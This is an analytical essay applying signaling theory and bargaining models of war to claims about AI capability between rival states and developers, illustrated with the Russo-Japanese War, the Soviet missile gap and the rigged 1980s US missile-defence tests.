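# Costly Signals and Cheap Talk in Claims About AI Capability

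## Why can a rival's claims about its AI not be taken at face value?

Signaling theory is the study of how people, firms and states try to change what others believe about them, and when others should believe their signals. Political scientists use it to explain crises between states, where each side knows its own forces better than its opponent does. Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. The US and Chinese governments want to know how good each other's AI systems are, and competing companies want to know the same about their rivals. Much of what they hear comes from people who built the systems and have a stake in what the listener believes.

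Suppose a company has trained a new model but not released it. Its engineers have watched the model work for weeks and know whether it can find undiscovered flaws in well-defended computer networks, but nobody outside the company does. This is *private information*, which is what a state or developer knows about its own capability or intentions and others do not. If the chief executive announces that the model can break into such networks, the announcement is a *signal*, a statement or action meant to change what an observer believes about the sender. It is also *cheap talk*, a statement that a speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true, and that nobody can check at the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's assurance of September 2026 that "[w]e are leading China, and all others,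 and will continue to do so." That assurance is also cheap talk to the extent that it concerns systems outsiders have never seen.

*Capability* is what the model can do. *Resolve* is the willingness to fight or accept losses, in this case a government's willingness to use the model against a rival and endure the retaliation. People easily confuse the two, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. A successful test of a cyber weapon is evidence of capability, but very little evidence of whether the country's leaders would risk a war over Taiwan.

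### The $100 example

The standard account of why such hidden knowledge matters between states comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). War harms everyone in it, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. Fearon set out to explain why they sometimes fail to.

His example has two states dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to either side: half of $100, less the $20. Neither should accept less than $30 at the table, but every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. In general terms, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Both sides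 then prefer peace wherever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, here $40. (Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the thing in dispute, which he thinks they usually can.)

All this depends on the two sides roughly agreeing on the odds. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80 and will accept no less, but $100 can't be divided to give both $80. A smaller disagreement can still leave room for a deal. If each state puts its chances at 65 percent, each values war at $45, which leaves $10 to bargain over. At 70 percent, each values war at $50, and nothing is left.

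Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this kind of disagreement likely because it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and the methods for assessing it are imprecise and often fail. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

Fearon considers national pride, the complexity of war, and private information as possible sources of conflicting estimates. He holds that only private information can make fully rational leaders disagree, since two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same probability. For AI, complexity probably deserves more weight than Fearon gives it. Two competent teams can study the same test results for the same model and still disagree about what it would do in a war, and complete honesty from the developer would not resolve their disagreement.

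### Why talking does not settle it

States cannot always solve the problem of private information by sharing it, as a small extension of the $100 example shows. State A makes a demand, and state B either gives in or fights. Both know that the odds are even, but A does not know B's resolve, which is how much fighting would cost B relative to what it has at stake. That cost may be $20 or only $5, so B values war at either $30 or $45. If A demands $54, B will give in either way, since even the more determined B would rather keep $46 than fight. If A demands $69, B is left with $31, which only the less determined B would accept.

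If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is the less determined kind, the bold demand brings A about $61 on average (0.8 × $69 + 0.2 × $30). That is more than the safe $54, so A makes the bold demand and accepts a 20% chance of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off. The more a state offers, the more likely the other side is to accept, but the less the state keeps. The two states may therefore fight even though they agree completely about who is stronger.

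Before A makes its demand, B could declare that fighting would cost it only $5. If A believed this and cut its demand to $54, the less determined B would make the same declaration, because it would keep $46 instead of $31. Since both kinds of B would say the same thing, A learns nothing from the declaration and still demands $69, and the risk of war remains one in five.

Fearon proved that if state B makes an announcement that does not affect either side's payoffs, state A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. This holds in any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) in which A does not choose its demand at random. The proof covers the case where B's cost of fighting is hidden. In the text, Fearon extends the claim to hidden capability, because weak and strong states alike would rather face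 a smaller demand. The same reasoning applies if B announces, "Our unreleased model can disable your air defences."

The announcement may still be true. The determined B told the truth and gained nothing by it. Similarly, on 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and he meant it. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already discounted such warnings, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

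Fearon allows that talk is sometimes credible. In some kinds of bargaining, it can show that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, and states that deal with each other often enough, over similar enough matters, may build reputations that give their words some weight. A state can also send a costly signal, which informs the observer because a state with less capability or resolve might not have wanted to take the same action.

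### Exaggerating and hiding: Japan and Russia in 1904

The example so far gives B a reason to look strong, but Fearon also describes reasons to look weak. A state may exaggerate its capability or its willingness to fight in order to deter later challenges or win concessions now. It may also hide its capability if showing it would leave the state more vulnerable or spoil a first strike, and it may hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. An observer therefore cannot take either a boast or a modest claim at face value.

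His example of hidden capability is the Russo-Japanese War. On the eve of war, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that decided for war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to well over 100 percent. Russia, confident in its strength, had made no real concession over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals the two governments exchanged in 1903. Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had.

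The Japanese had good grounds for their higher estimate. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that Europeans had hardly seen fight. (The British, as Japan's recent allies, were better informed than other Europeans.) But Japan could not convince Russia by announcing that its forces were good, because Russia had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have let Russia prepare, making the plan less effective.

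A state with a powerful AI system could be in much the same position. If it says the system has found a way into a rival's military network, the rival may dismiss the claim. The state could prove it by describing the way in, but the rival would then close it.

It is less certain how common such cases are. Fearon conceded that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealed capability. He also argued that if private information about strength were often important, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude that an enemy who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear instance. Leaders do often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He suspected that the difficulty of judging complicated matters might explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. This suggests that a government's tough bargaining will persuade few people that its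 AI models are good, and that most will want evidence about the models themselves.

### Who knows, and who is listening

In Fearon's account, states know their own strength, but with AI, companies hold much of that knowledge. Sarah Kreps writes that AI has no visible indicator like a missile count, in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and the commercial developers who lead much of the most advanced work have timelines and incentives that can diverge from their governments'. Kreps expects this to weaken signaling and raise the chance of an escalation that no government planned. A government may even have limited knowledge of the models built in its own country, in which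 case its statements about national strength repeat what companies have chosen to tell it.

A foreign observer may not distinguish between a company and its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the United States government can buy capabilities from independent firms, and has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The paper also cites research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. Rivals who see firms this way will take a product announcement as news about the military balance, whatever the firm intended.

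AI companies seldom direct their claims at rival states. Fearon's model has one speaker and one listener, but when a chief executive describes a new AI system, investors, customers, regulators and rival states all hear it. Investors and customers reward claims of strength, so an analyst in Beijing may mistake a sales pitch for a threat from Washington. Regulators may respond to the same claims with restrictions, which gives the company a reason to describe the system as safe and manageable too.

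The analyst also cannot correct for salesmanship by discounting claims by a fixed amount, because only the speaker knows which audience it most wanted to move. Having several audiences can help a little, because a claim that attracts investors and also brings in a regulator has some downside for the speaker. The size of that downside depends on what the regulator can do.

### What better information would not fix

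Fearon treats commitment problems as a separate cause of war that can operate even between states with no secrets from each other. A commitment problem exists when both sides would prefer some deal to fighting but one of them would have a reason to break it later. This cause could therefore remain even if every state knew exactly what its rivals' AI could do.

The $100 example can be extended to this case. Suppose the two states divide $100 in each of three years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. War still costs each side $20. The odds are even this year, but both states know that from next year A would win nine times in ten. B would then gain nothing by fighting, because a one-in-ten chance of the remaining $200 is worth only the $20 that war costs, so A could leave it nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most $100 to B, even if A gives it all of the first year's money.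 Fighting now is worth $130, an even chance of $300 less the $20 cost. Both states would prefer an equal split every year, which would give each $150, but B attacks because A cannot bind itself to keep to that split once it is stronger.

Patell and Guest make the same distinction for AI. Complete information about motives and capabilities would remove the danger of preventive war if ignorance were its only cause. But if a state far ahead in AI would have a reason to break its promises, removing the danger requires changing what that state could gain or do. They doubt that AI will give any state so decisive an advantage, but note that fear of one could itself be dangerous. Powell argues that scholars of war have relied too heavily on informational explanations, which often account poorly for long conflicts. That seems right for wars that last for years, since by then each side has seen much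 of what the other can do.

Convincing evidence of a rival's strength can make a commitment problem worse. In the example, B attacks precisely when it is sure that A is about to pull ahead. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over seemingly harmless AI research by a nuclear-armed rival. They think war would be more likely if the rival's systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

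## What makes a signal of capability believable?

If strong and weak developers would make the same announcement, a listener learns nothing from it. A signal is believable if a weak developer would not send it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out when a signal meets this condition. His example is an employer who cannot see how productive a job applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has.

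Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. In this example, education makes nobody more productive, but the same amount of it costs the more productive applicants half as much. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If reaching that level costs less productive applicants 1.5, they won't do it for a raise of 1, but the more productive applicants will, because it costs them only 0.75. The employer's hires then confirm its guess that educated applicants are the more productive ones. This works only if the requirement is set at the right level. If meeting it cost the less productive applicants 0.8, everyone would meet it. If it cost them 2.5, nobody would, because even the more productive applicants would be paying 1.25 for a raise of 1.

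In general, a signal of capability is believable only if a capable sender would lose less by sending it than it would gain from being believed, while an incapable sender would lose more. Economists call this separation because the two kinds of sender then behave differently.

Suppose a developer would gain 10 units of benefit if observers believed that its model could find undiscovered flaws in well-defended networks, and that it can submit the model to an outside test. If the model has this ability, the developer loses 2 units by taking the test, in staff time and in secrets given away. A developer without such a model would have to cheat, perhaps by having human experts do the work in secret, and would lose 15 units through the expense and the risk of exposure. Taking and passing the test would therefore leave the capable developer 8 units better off and the incapable one 5 units worse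 off. Only the capable developer has a reason to take the test, so observers can believe whoever passes.

Expense alone is no evidence of capability. If a public payment of 6 replaced the test, it would cost either developer the same. If observers took the payment as proof, both developers would end up 4 ahead by making it, so both would pay and observers could not tell them apart. A larger payment would not help, because both developers would pay any amount below 10 and neither would pay more than 10.

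The example assumes that both developers gain equally from being believed. If customers find out within months that a model doesn't work, being believed might be worth 10 to the capable developer and only 4 to the other, so only the capable developer would gain by paying 6. A rival government that never gets to use the model may never find out, so the same payment may not separate the two developers when they are trying to convince that government.

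Spence adds that a signal can be easier to produce for people who are good at one kind of work but not for people who are good at another. Hard mathematics problems may separate AI models that are strong at mathematics from weaker ones without showing how well either would do at cyber operations. Spence also confined his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers make claims every few months, so a false claim can make the next one less credible, which gives them some further reason not to bluff.

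Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one. The capable developer's cost of 2 could be zero and the condition would still hold.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make a signal costly. It can sink costs, by spending something it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer a penalty if it later backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek observed that these differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of signal. The examples below imagine a government that threatens to use an AI cyber weapon if a rival blockades an island.

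| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does the sender's later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | The government stages an expensive exercise that leaves its forces no better prepared |
| Installment | Later | No | It signs a binding ten-year lease on computing capacity for the weapon |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: carrying out the threat offsets some of it | It protects its own hospitals and power grid, so that retaliation would hurt less |
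| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it backs down | Its president promises on television to respond |

Real signals usually mix these types. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report just before he decided to write his 26 October letter proposing a settlement. Quek counts both American steps as reducible costs. They made a war less costly to fight, though neither would have helped the United States win a battle.

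Pure sunk costs seem to be rare. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples that international relations scholars commonly give and found almost no clear-cut cases. States prefer to spend on things that improve their chances of winning or that pay part of the cost of war in advance. AI spending is probably similar. A government that builds an enormous data centre wants the computing power, and what rivals infer from it is mostly a by-product.

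### How people respond to costly signals

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned each at random to one of four experiments. All of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. They then read that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Each experiment described a different type of cost. The participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

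| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a large cost clearly raised the rating, but a small one did no better than none. Installment costs showed the same pattern only weakly. The difference between no cost and the highest cost could easily be chance (p = 0.147), though the difference between low and high probably was not (p = 0.040). Only reducible costs raised the rating with each increase in cost, perhaps because X would get its money back by carrying out the threat, which gives it a reason to do so whatever the sum.

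The threat in the first column costs nothing and is the same under all four headings, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on its description in the experiment. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the 0.85 that the highest sunk cost added, so it seems safer to compare numbers within a row than between rows.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three earlier experiments on how people send and respond to threats. Participants played signaling games online and in a laboratory at MIT, with rewards that depended on their choices. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to send a costly threat, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not back down as the senders expected. A free threat deterred 51 percent of the receivers who got one online and 56 percent at MIT, and paying for the threat made no clear difference.

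Sending the costly threat in those games took 2 points on the same ten-point scale. In theory, only a resolved sender should have paid that, so receivers should have treated the threat as proof of resolve. Together with the later results, this suggests that people respond more to how large a cost looks than to whether a bluffer would have paid it. If analysts have the same habit, they will overrate an expensive AI announcement and underrate a cheap test that a weak model could not pass.

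*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and on the public. Both tied hands and sunk costs raised estimates of resolve in both groups. The politicians differed a good deal in how much credibility they gave the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences, but their military and political experience did not. Two officials may therefore draw different conclusions from the same signal from Beijing, even if both have served for a long time.

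### From resolve to capability

All of these experiments concern threats to fight, as does most of the theory behind them. An irresolute government can stage an exercise or make a promise on television but would rather not bear the cost, so an observer who sees a government do so learns something about what it wants. A sender that lacks a capability, however, may be unable to produce evidence of it, no matter how much it is willing to sacrifice.

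This makes sunk costs a poor guide to capability, since a rich state with mediocre models can spend as much as one with excellent models. Tied hands can work well if payment depends on the model's performance and not on the sender's decisions. Suppose a developer promises to pay its customers 20 if its model fails an agreed outside test. A capable developer with a 5 percent chance of failing expects to pay 1, while an incapable developer with a 90 percent chance expects to pay 18. If being believed is worth 10, only the capable developer will offer the guarantee.

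Reducible costs can work the same way. A developer might spend 12 on equipment to serve customers who will come only if the model works. The capable developer earns back 10, for a net cost of 2, while the incapable one loses all 12. Both examples assume that developers know how good their models are, but a developer that overestimates its model may offer the guarantee in good faith.

Observers believe some evidence because the sender cannot easily manipulate it. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), called this kind of evidence an *index*. Spence borrowed the term and narrowed it to observable characteristics that a person cannot alter at will. In his sense, education is a signal because a job applicant can get more of it, while age is an index because the applicant has no control over it. The electricity that a data centre draws is closer to an index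 of computing activity than anything in a press release. It is a weaker index of capability, because a developer can use a great deal of computing power and still train a poor model. A developer that learns which index its rivals watch also has a reason to look for ways to alter it.

Readers can check other kinds of evidence directly, without reasoning about anyone's motives. If a developer publishes a proof of an unsolved mathematical problem in a form that a computer can verify line by line, readers can confirm the proof without trusting the developer. They still need separate evidence that the model found the proof without much human help.

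### Armies that simply showed their strength

David Lindsey argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) that strength has been easier to prove than the usual theory suggests. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already beaten off one attack by a smaller force and refused several demands to surrender. He then said that if the Confederates were as strong as they claimed, they could let him see for himself. They agreed, and Wilder rode along their lines, counted the guns and surrendered.

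Lindsey gives other cases. At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet captured officers from the relief force they had just defeated. In 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. The British and Bismarck each revealed something their opponent had reason to doubt, and lost little by doing so.

These cases count against the idea that a credible signal must be costly, but they fit the separating condition very well. The ride took almost no effort for the Confederates because they had the men and the guns, whereas a small force would have had to fake an army. Lindsey chose his examples to prove that such displays can succeed, so they do not show how often they do. His article also describes a successful deception. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies persuaded the Germans that they had a large army in the eastern Mediterranean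 ready to attack Greece, and the Germans moved forces away from Sicily. No such army existed. Wilder had gone to look for himself, whereas the Germans were relying on evidence that the Allies had partly arranged. An outside tester who chooses the questions is closer to Wilder's position than someone watching a recorded demonstration.

Lindsey's main argument is that states may keep their strength secret even when they could prove it for free, because an informed opponent fights better. In the $100 example, suppose a state would win half the time if its rival knew its plans and 75 percent of the time if the rival did not. If the state reveals its plans, war is worth $30 to each side, as before, and an even division of the savings from peace gives each of them $50. If it keeps its plans secret and fights, it can expect $75 less the $20 cost of war, or $55, so it prefers to fight unless its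 uninformed rival offers more than that. Weak states can have the same reason for secrecy, because a rival that overestimates them may waste forces guarding against attacks they cannot make. The Allies gained from Germany's fear that they might invade Greece, although they did not have the forces to do it.

The Confederates lost little by letting Wilder count their guns, because the guns worked just as well afterwards. A developer can likewise demonstrate a model's general skill at programming or mathematics repeatedly without making the model worse. But a secret way into a rival's network, like Japan's war plan in 1904, becomes less useful once revealed. Observers should therefore expect better evidence about general skill than about the specific military uses that governments worry about most.

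### When cheap talk still informs

Fearon's result that announcements change nothing depends on how sharply the two sides' interests conflict. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when the speaker's and the listener's interests differ but partly overlap, talk can carry some information, though it is usually vague.

Suppose a developer tells its government how good its model is at breaking into networks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The government starts out thinking every value equally likely, and will spend on defences according to its best estimate. The developer sells defensive tools and would like that estimate to be 10 points too high. If the government believed exact figures, the developer would add 10 points to the true one, so an exact figure isn't credible. But the developer can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30". The government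 will then estimate 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose true value is 30 would like the government to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the two ranges. With a lower value it prefers the estimate of 15, and with a higher value it prefers 65, so it never gains by choosing the wrong range.

If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no statement would be informative. In the theory, talk loses much of its value as interests move apart, as *MONEY TALKS?*, an experimental article on cheap talk and costly signals, also notes. In the example, the low claim is also more precise than the high one, because "below 30" covers 30 points and "above 30" covers 70. When a developer wants to look strong, its admission that its model is weak usually deserves more attention than a boast.

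Talk between allies, or between a developer and a regulator with partly similar aims, may therefore be informative. Talk is least informative when it comes from a hostile state that wants its rival to concede as much as possible, since that state would like its rival to accept the highest believable estimate of its capability, whatever the truth.

### Capability and intentions

Writers who apply signaling theory to AI have mostly asked about intentions. In 2023, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*. *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to honour a promise or threat. This definition fits a promise to test models before release better than it fits a claim about capability, because a capability claim is already true or false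 and doesn't commit the developer to do anything.

CSET uses Quek's four types of costly signal. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continued accounting for chip use in data centres (installment costs) and investment in more interpretable models (reducible costs). These steps may show that a government or company intends to be careful, but they don't show that it has a powerful model, since a country well behind in AI could take all four. CSET also warns that officials can misread a signal when they lack context.

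Patell and Guest also use the four types to ask how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. The first difficulty they identify is the commitment problem. If an aggressive government would lose reputation worth 50 by breaking a promise but gain 1,000 from overwhelming AI superiority, it will make the promise now and break it later. The second difficulty is that new officials may take over, or existing ones may want different things once they have more power. Even a signal that accurately reveals a government's current intentions may therefore be a poor guide to its later ones.

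Evidence about capability avoids much of this. If a model passed a sound test in March, it could do the task in March, and a later election will not change that. The evidence still goes out of date, but failures do so more often than successes. A developer that failed the test in March may pass it by October, while one that passed will seldom lose the capability unless it withdraws or restricts the model.

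Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than signaling resolve because peaceful gestures often leave even an honest sender more vulnerable. Demonstrating strength doesn't have to increase the sender's vulnerability, unless it reveals the secret that makes the strength useful.

### A common measure

Evidence rarely separates capable and incapable developers completely. Some incapable developers will risk cheating on a test, and some capable ones will refuse to take it. The standard measure of how much a piece of evidence should count is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

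Suppose 80 percent of developers with a capability would take and pass a test, and 5 percent of those without it would too. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, which is 16. If 70 percent of each group would make a public payment, the ratio for the payment is 1, and an observer should ignore the payment however large it is. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the developer's claim.

The ratio multiplies the odds that the claim is true. If an analyst starts by giving the claim a 25 percent chance, the odds are 1 to 3. A pass with a ratio of 16 raises them to 16 to 3, or about 84 percent. Spence described employers as revising their beliefs in the same way when they learn more about applicants.

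The second number, the chance that a developer without the capability would have produced the same evidence, is usually the harder one to estimate. Observers may have seen many strong models take a test, but they seldom know how many weak developers could have cheated on it. If half of the weak developers could have cheated, the ratio falls from 16 to 1.6, and the same pass raises the analyst's estimate from 25 percent to only about 35 percent.

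## What does a weapon test prove?

A country without a long-range missile cannot fly one across a continent, so a test flight that outsiders can track is much better evidence than a boast. The test may still prove less than the government wants people to believe. A successful test shows that the device exists, but not that it works reliably, that it would work against an opponent trying to defeat it, or that the government has it in large numbers.

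One success is weak evidence of reliability. A missile that works 90 percent of the time is three times as likely to succeed on a given flight as one that works 30 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the government can make four attempts and announce only a success, the less reliable missile has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. Observers therefore need to know how many attempts failed.

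### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket meant to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet announcement said the missile could reach "any part of the world", according to HISTORY.com's *Russia tests an intercontinental ballistic missile* (2009). Several weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) recounts. Radio operators around the world picked up Sputnik's signal, so people outside the Soviet Union could confirm the launch for themselves.

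Together these events were strong evidence that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach America. They were much weaker evidence of a working weapon, which also has to hit its target and bring its warhead back through the atmosphere intact. The dummy warhead on the August flight broke up on the way down. The events gave no evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had or would build.

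Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, soon made claims about numbers too. According to the CIA (1959), he made the first public Soviet references to "production" of the ICBM in November 1957. A year later he told the Communist Party's Central Committee that production "has been set up successfully". The CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM capability* (1959) lists that speech, along with a Soviet delegate's remark to Americans over dinner at the Geneva arms talks that the missiles were in mass production. Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages", which the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cites as an example of the incentive to exaggerate.

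Khrushchev often mentioned the missiles and the satellites together. The Press' *Production Of Rockets* (1959) reported that when he told a party congress in January 1959 that ICBM production had started, he also listed the rockets that had launched the Sputniks. HISTORY.com's *Nikita Khrushchev challenges United States to a missile shooting match* describes an interview in which he argued that the United States had no ICBMs, because if it had, "she would have launched her own sputnik."

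The test and the satellite made people more likely to believe the claim about production, although neither was evidence for it. Khrushchev could have made the same claim even if the factory had been empty. But people who had doubted Soviet rocketry before Sputnik had been wrong, so they were slower to doubt the next claim.

### What American analysts believed

In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies adopted *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a secret estimate that the State Department has since published. It expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready on launchers by the middle of 1961. Later estimates came down steeply:

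| Source | Soviet ICBM strength around mid-1961 | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers | 185 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Not shown here |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | About 50 |

The true number was even lower. The historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts it at four.

Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the reason for the error. Analysts based the February 1960 estimate partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. For example, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers would give it a very good chance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of the crash programme that such a force would require, so they settled on a smaller force that Soviet planners might think sufficient. All the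 agencies agreed that Soviet industry could build several hundred missiles, and the analysts had good evidence of that capacity, but they were guessing how many the Soviet Union would want.

The agencies' estimates also differed widely. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a memorandum from May 1961, the Army and Navy had predicted in 1960 that 50 missiles would be on launchers by mid-1961, while the CIA had predicted 150 and the Air Force 200. The Arms Control Association points out that the bodies that make such judgments often benefit when people accept the most alarming projections. That may help explain the Air Force's figures, but the CIA's estimate was also far too high, and the CIA had no bombers or missiles to fund.

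### The correction

According to *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined photographs from the Corona spy satellites in January 1961. They found no R-7 launchers, which were large and should have been easy to spot. Gilpatric later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that by February or March they had concluded that the idea of a missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off" and that the United States was ahead.

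The intelligence agencies took longer. Their September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), attributes a "sharp downward revision" to new evidence. Analysts had learned that missile sites in the field closely resembled the installations at Soviet test ranges, so they knew what to look for. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found only five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes.

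Finding so few was good evidence that few existed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the Soviet Union had 160 launchers in 20 complexes of eight, and analysts had an even chance of finding each complex. They would have about a 2 percent chance of finding five or fewer. If the country had only a handful of complexes, finding so few would be unsurprising. Failing to find more is informative when analysts know how much of the ground they have searched.

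The estimate also suggested why the Soviet Union had deployed so few of a successful missile. The R-7 had proved "powerful and reliable" but was probably too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale, so Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and work on a smaller successor. A missile could therefore test well and hardly be deployed. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed, arguing that the missile's early availability and high performance record indicated that the Soviet Union had deployed "substantial" numbers. He was treating evidence that the missile was reliable as evidence of how many had been deployed.

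Soviet claims of great striking power had some basis. The September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at about 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Khrushchev exaggerated about the missiles that could reach the United States.

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* noted that both the State Department and President Kennedy had approved the text. The speech was only a statement, but Soviet leaders could compare it with the small number of ICBMs they knew they had. The American government probably would not have made such a claim if it still believed the Soviets had hundreds of missiles. Gilpatric therefore did not have to publish any satellite photographs for Soviet leaders to conclude that their bluff had probably failed.

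### A test the US Army planned to fake

The R-7 did fly, and the deception was in what Khrushchev said afterwards. A government can also stage the test itself. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army flew four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment, an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it in space. Crews launched the targets from California and the interceptors from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor had to find its target with an infrared sensor, which detects heat, and steer into it. The first three interceptors missed, and the fourth hit its target on 10 June 1984.

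In August 1993 the *New York Times* reported that former officials alleged the programme had rigged the fourth test. The *Los Angeles Times* summarised the report in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, examined the records and published *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994).

The GAO found that the Defense Department did plan to deceive the Soviet Union about American missile defences by making near misses look like hits. Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) explains that an explosive on the target would go off even if the interceptor missed. Officials hoped to affect arms control talks and Soviet spending on countermeasures. The plan was in place for the first two tests, but the interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to fool anyone, and the department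 dropped it before the third.

The GAO concluded that the fourth hit was real. The interceptor's own infrared sensor guided it to the target, and the collision destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge. Critics suspected that a radar beacon on the target had guided the interceptor. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history in The Eagle, quotes the investigators as finding that the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon, which was there for tracking and safety. The Army has an obvious interest in this account, but the account agrees with the GAO's published summary.

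The Defense Department had, however, made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. The GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. The GAO also found that the department had not told Congress about the enhancement or the deception plan, but concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. Senator David Pryor, who had requested the investigation, remained convinced that the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception.

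The hit showed that an interceptor could steer itself into a target that its sensor could see. The GAO's findings do not establish whether it would have hit a target of ordinary visibility, but the engineers would have had less reason to change the target if they had been sure it would. The findings also do not establish that Soviet leaders ever believed a failed test had succeeded. But if the early interceptors had come closer, Soviet observers might have seen an explosion in space and been unable to tell whether anything had hit the target.

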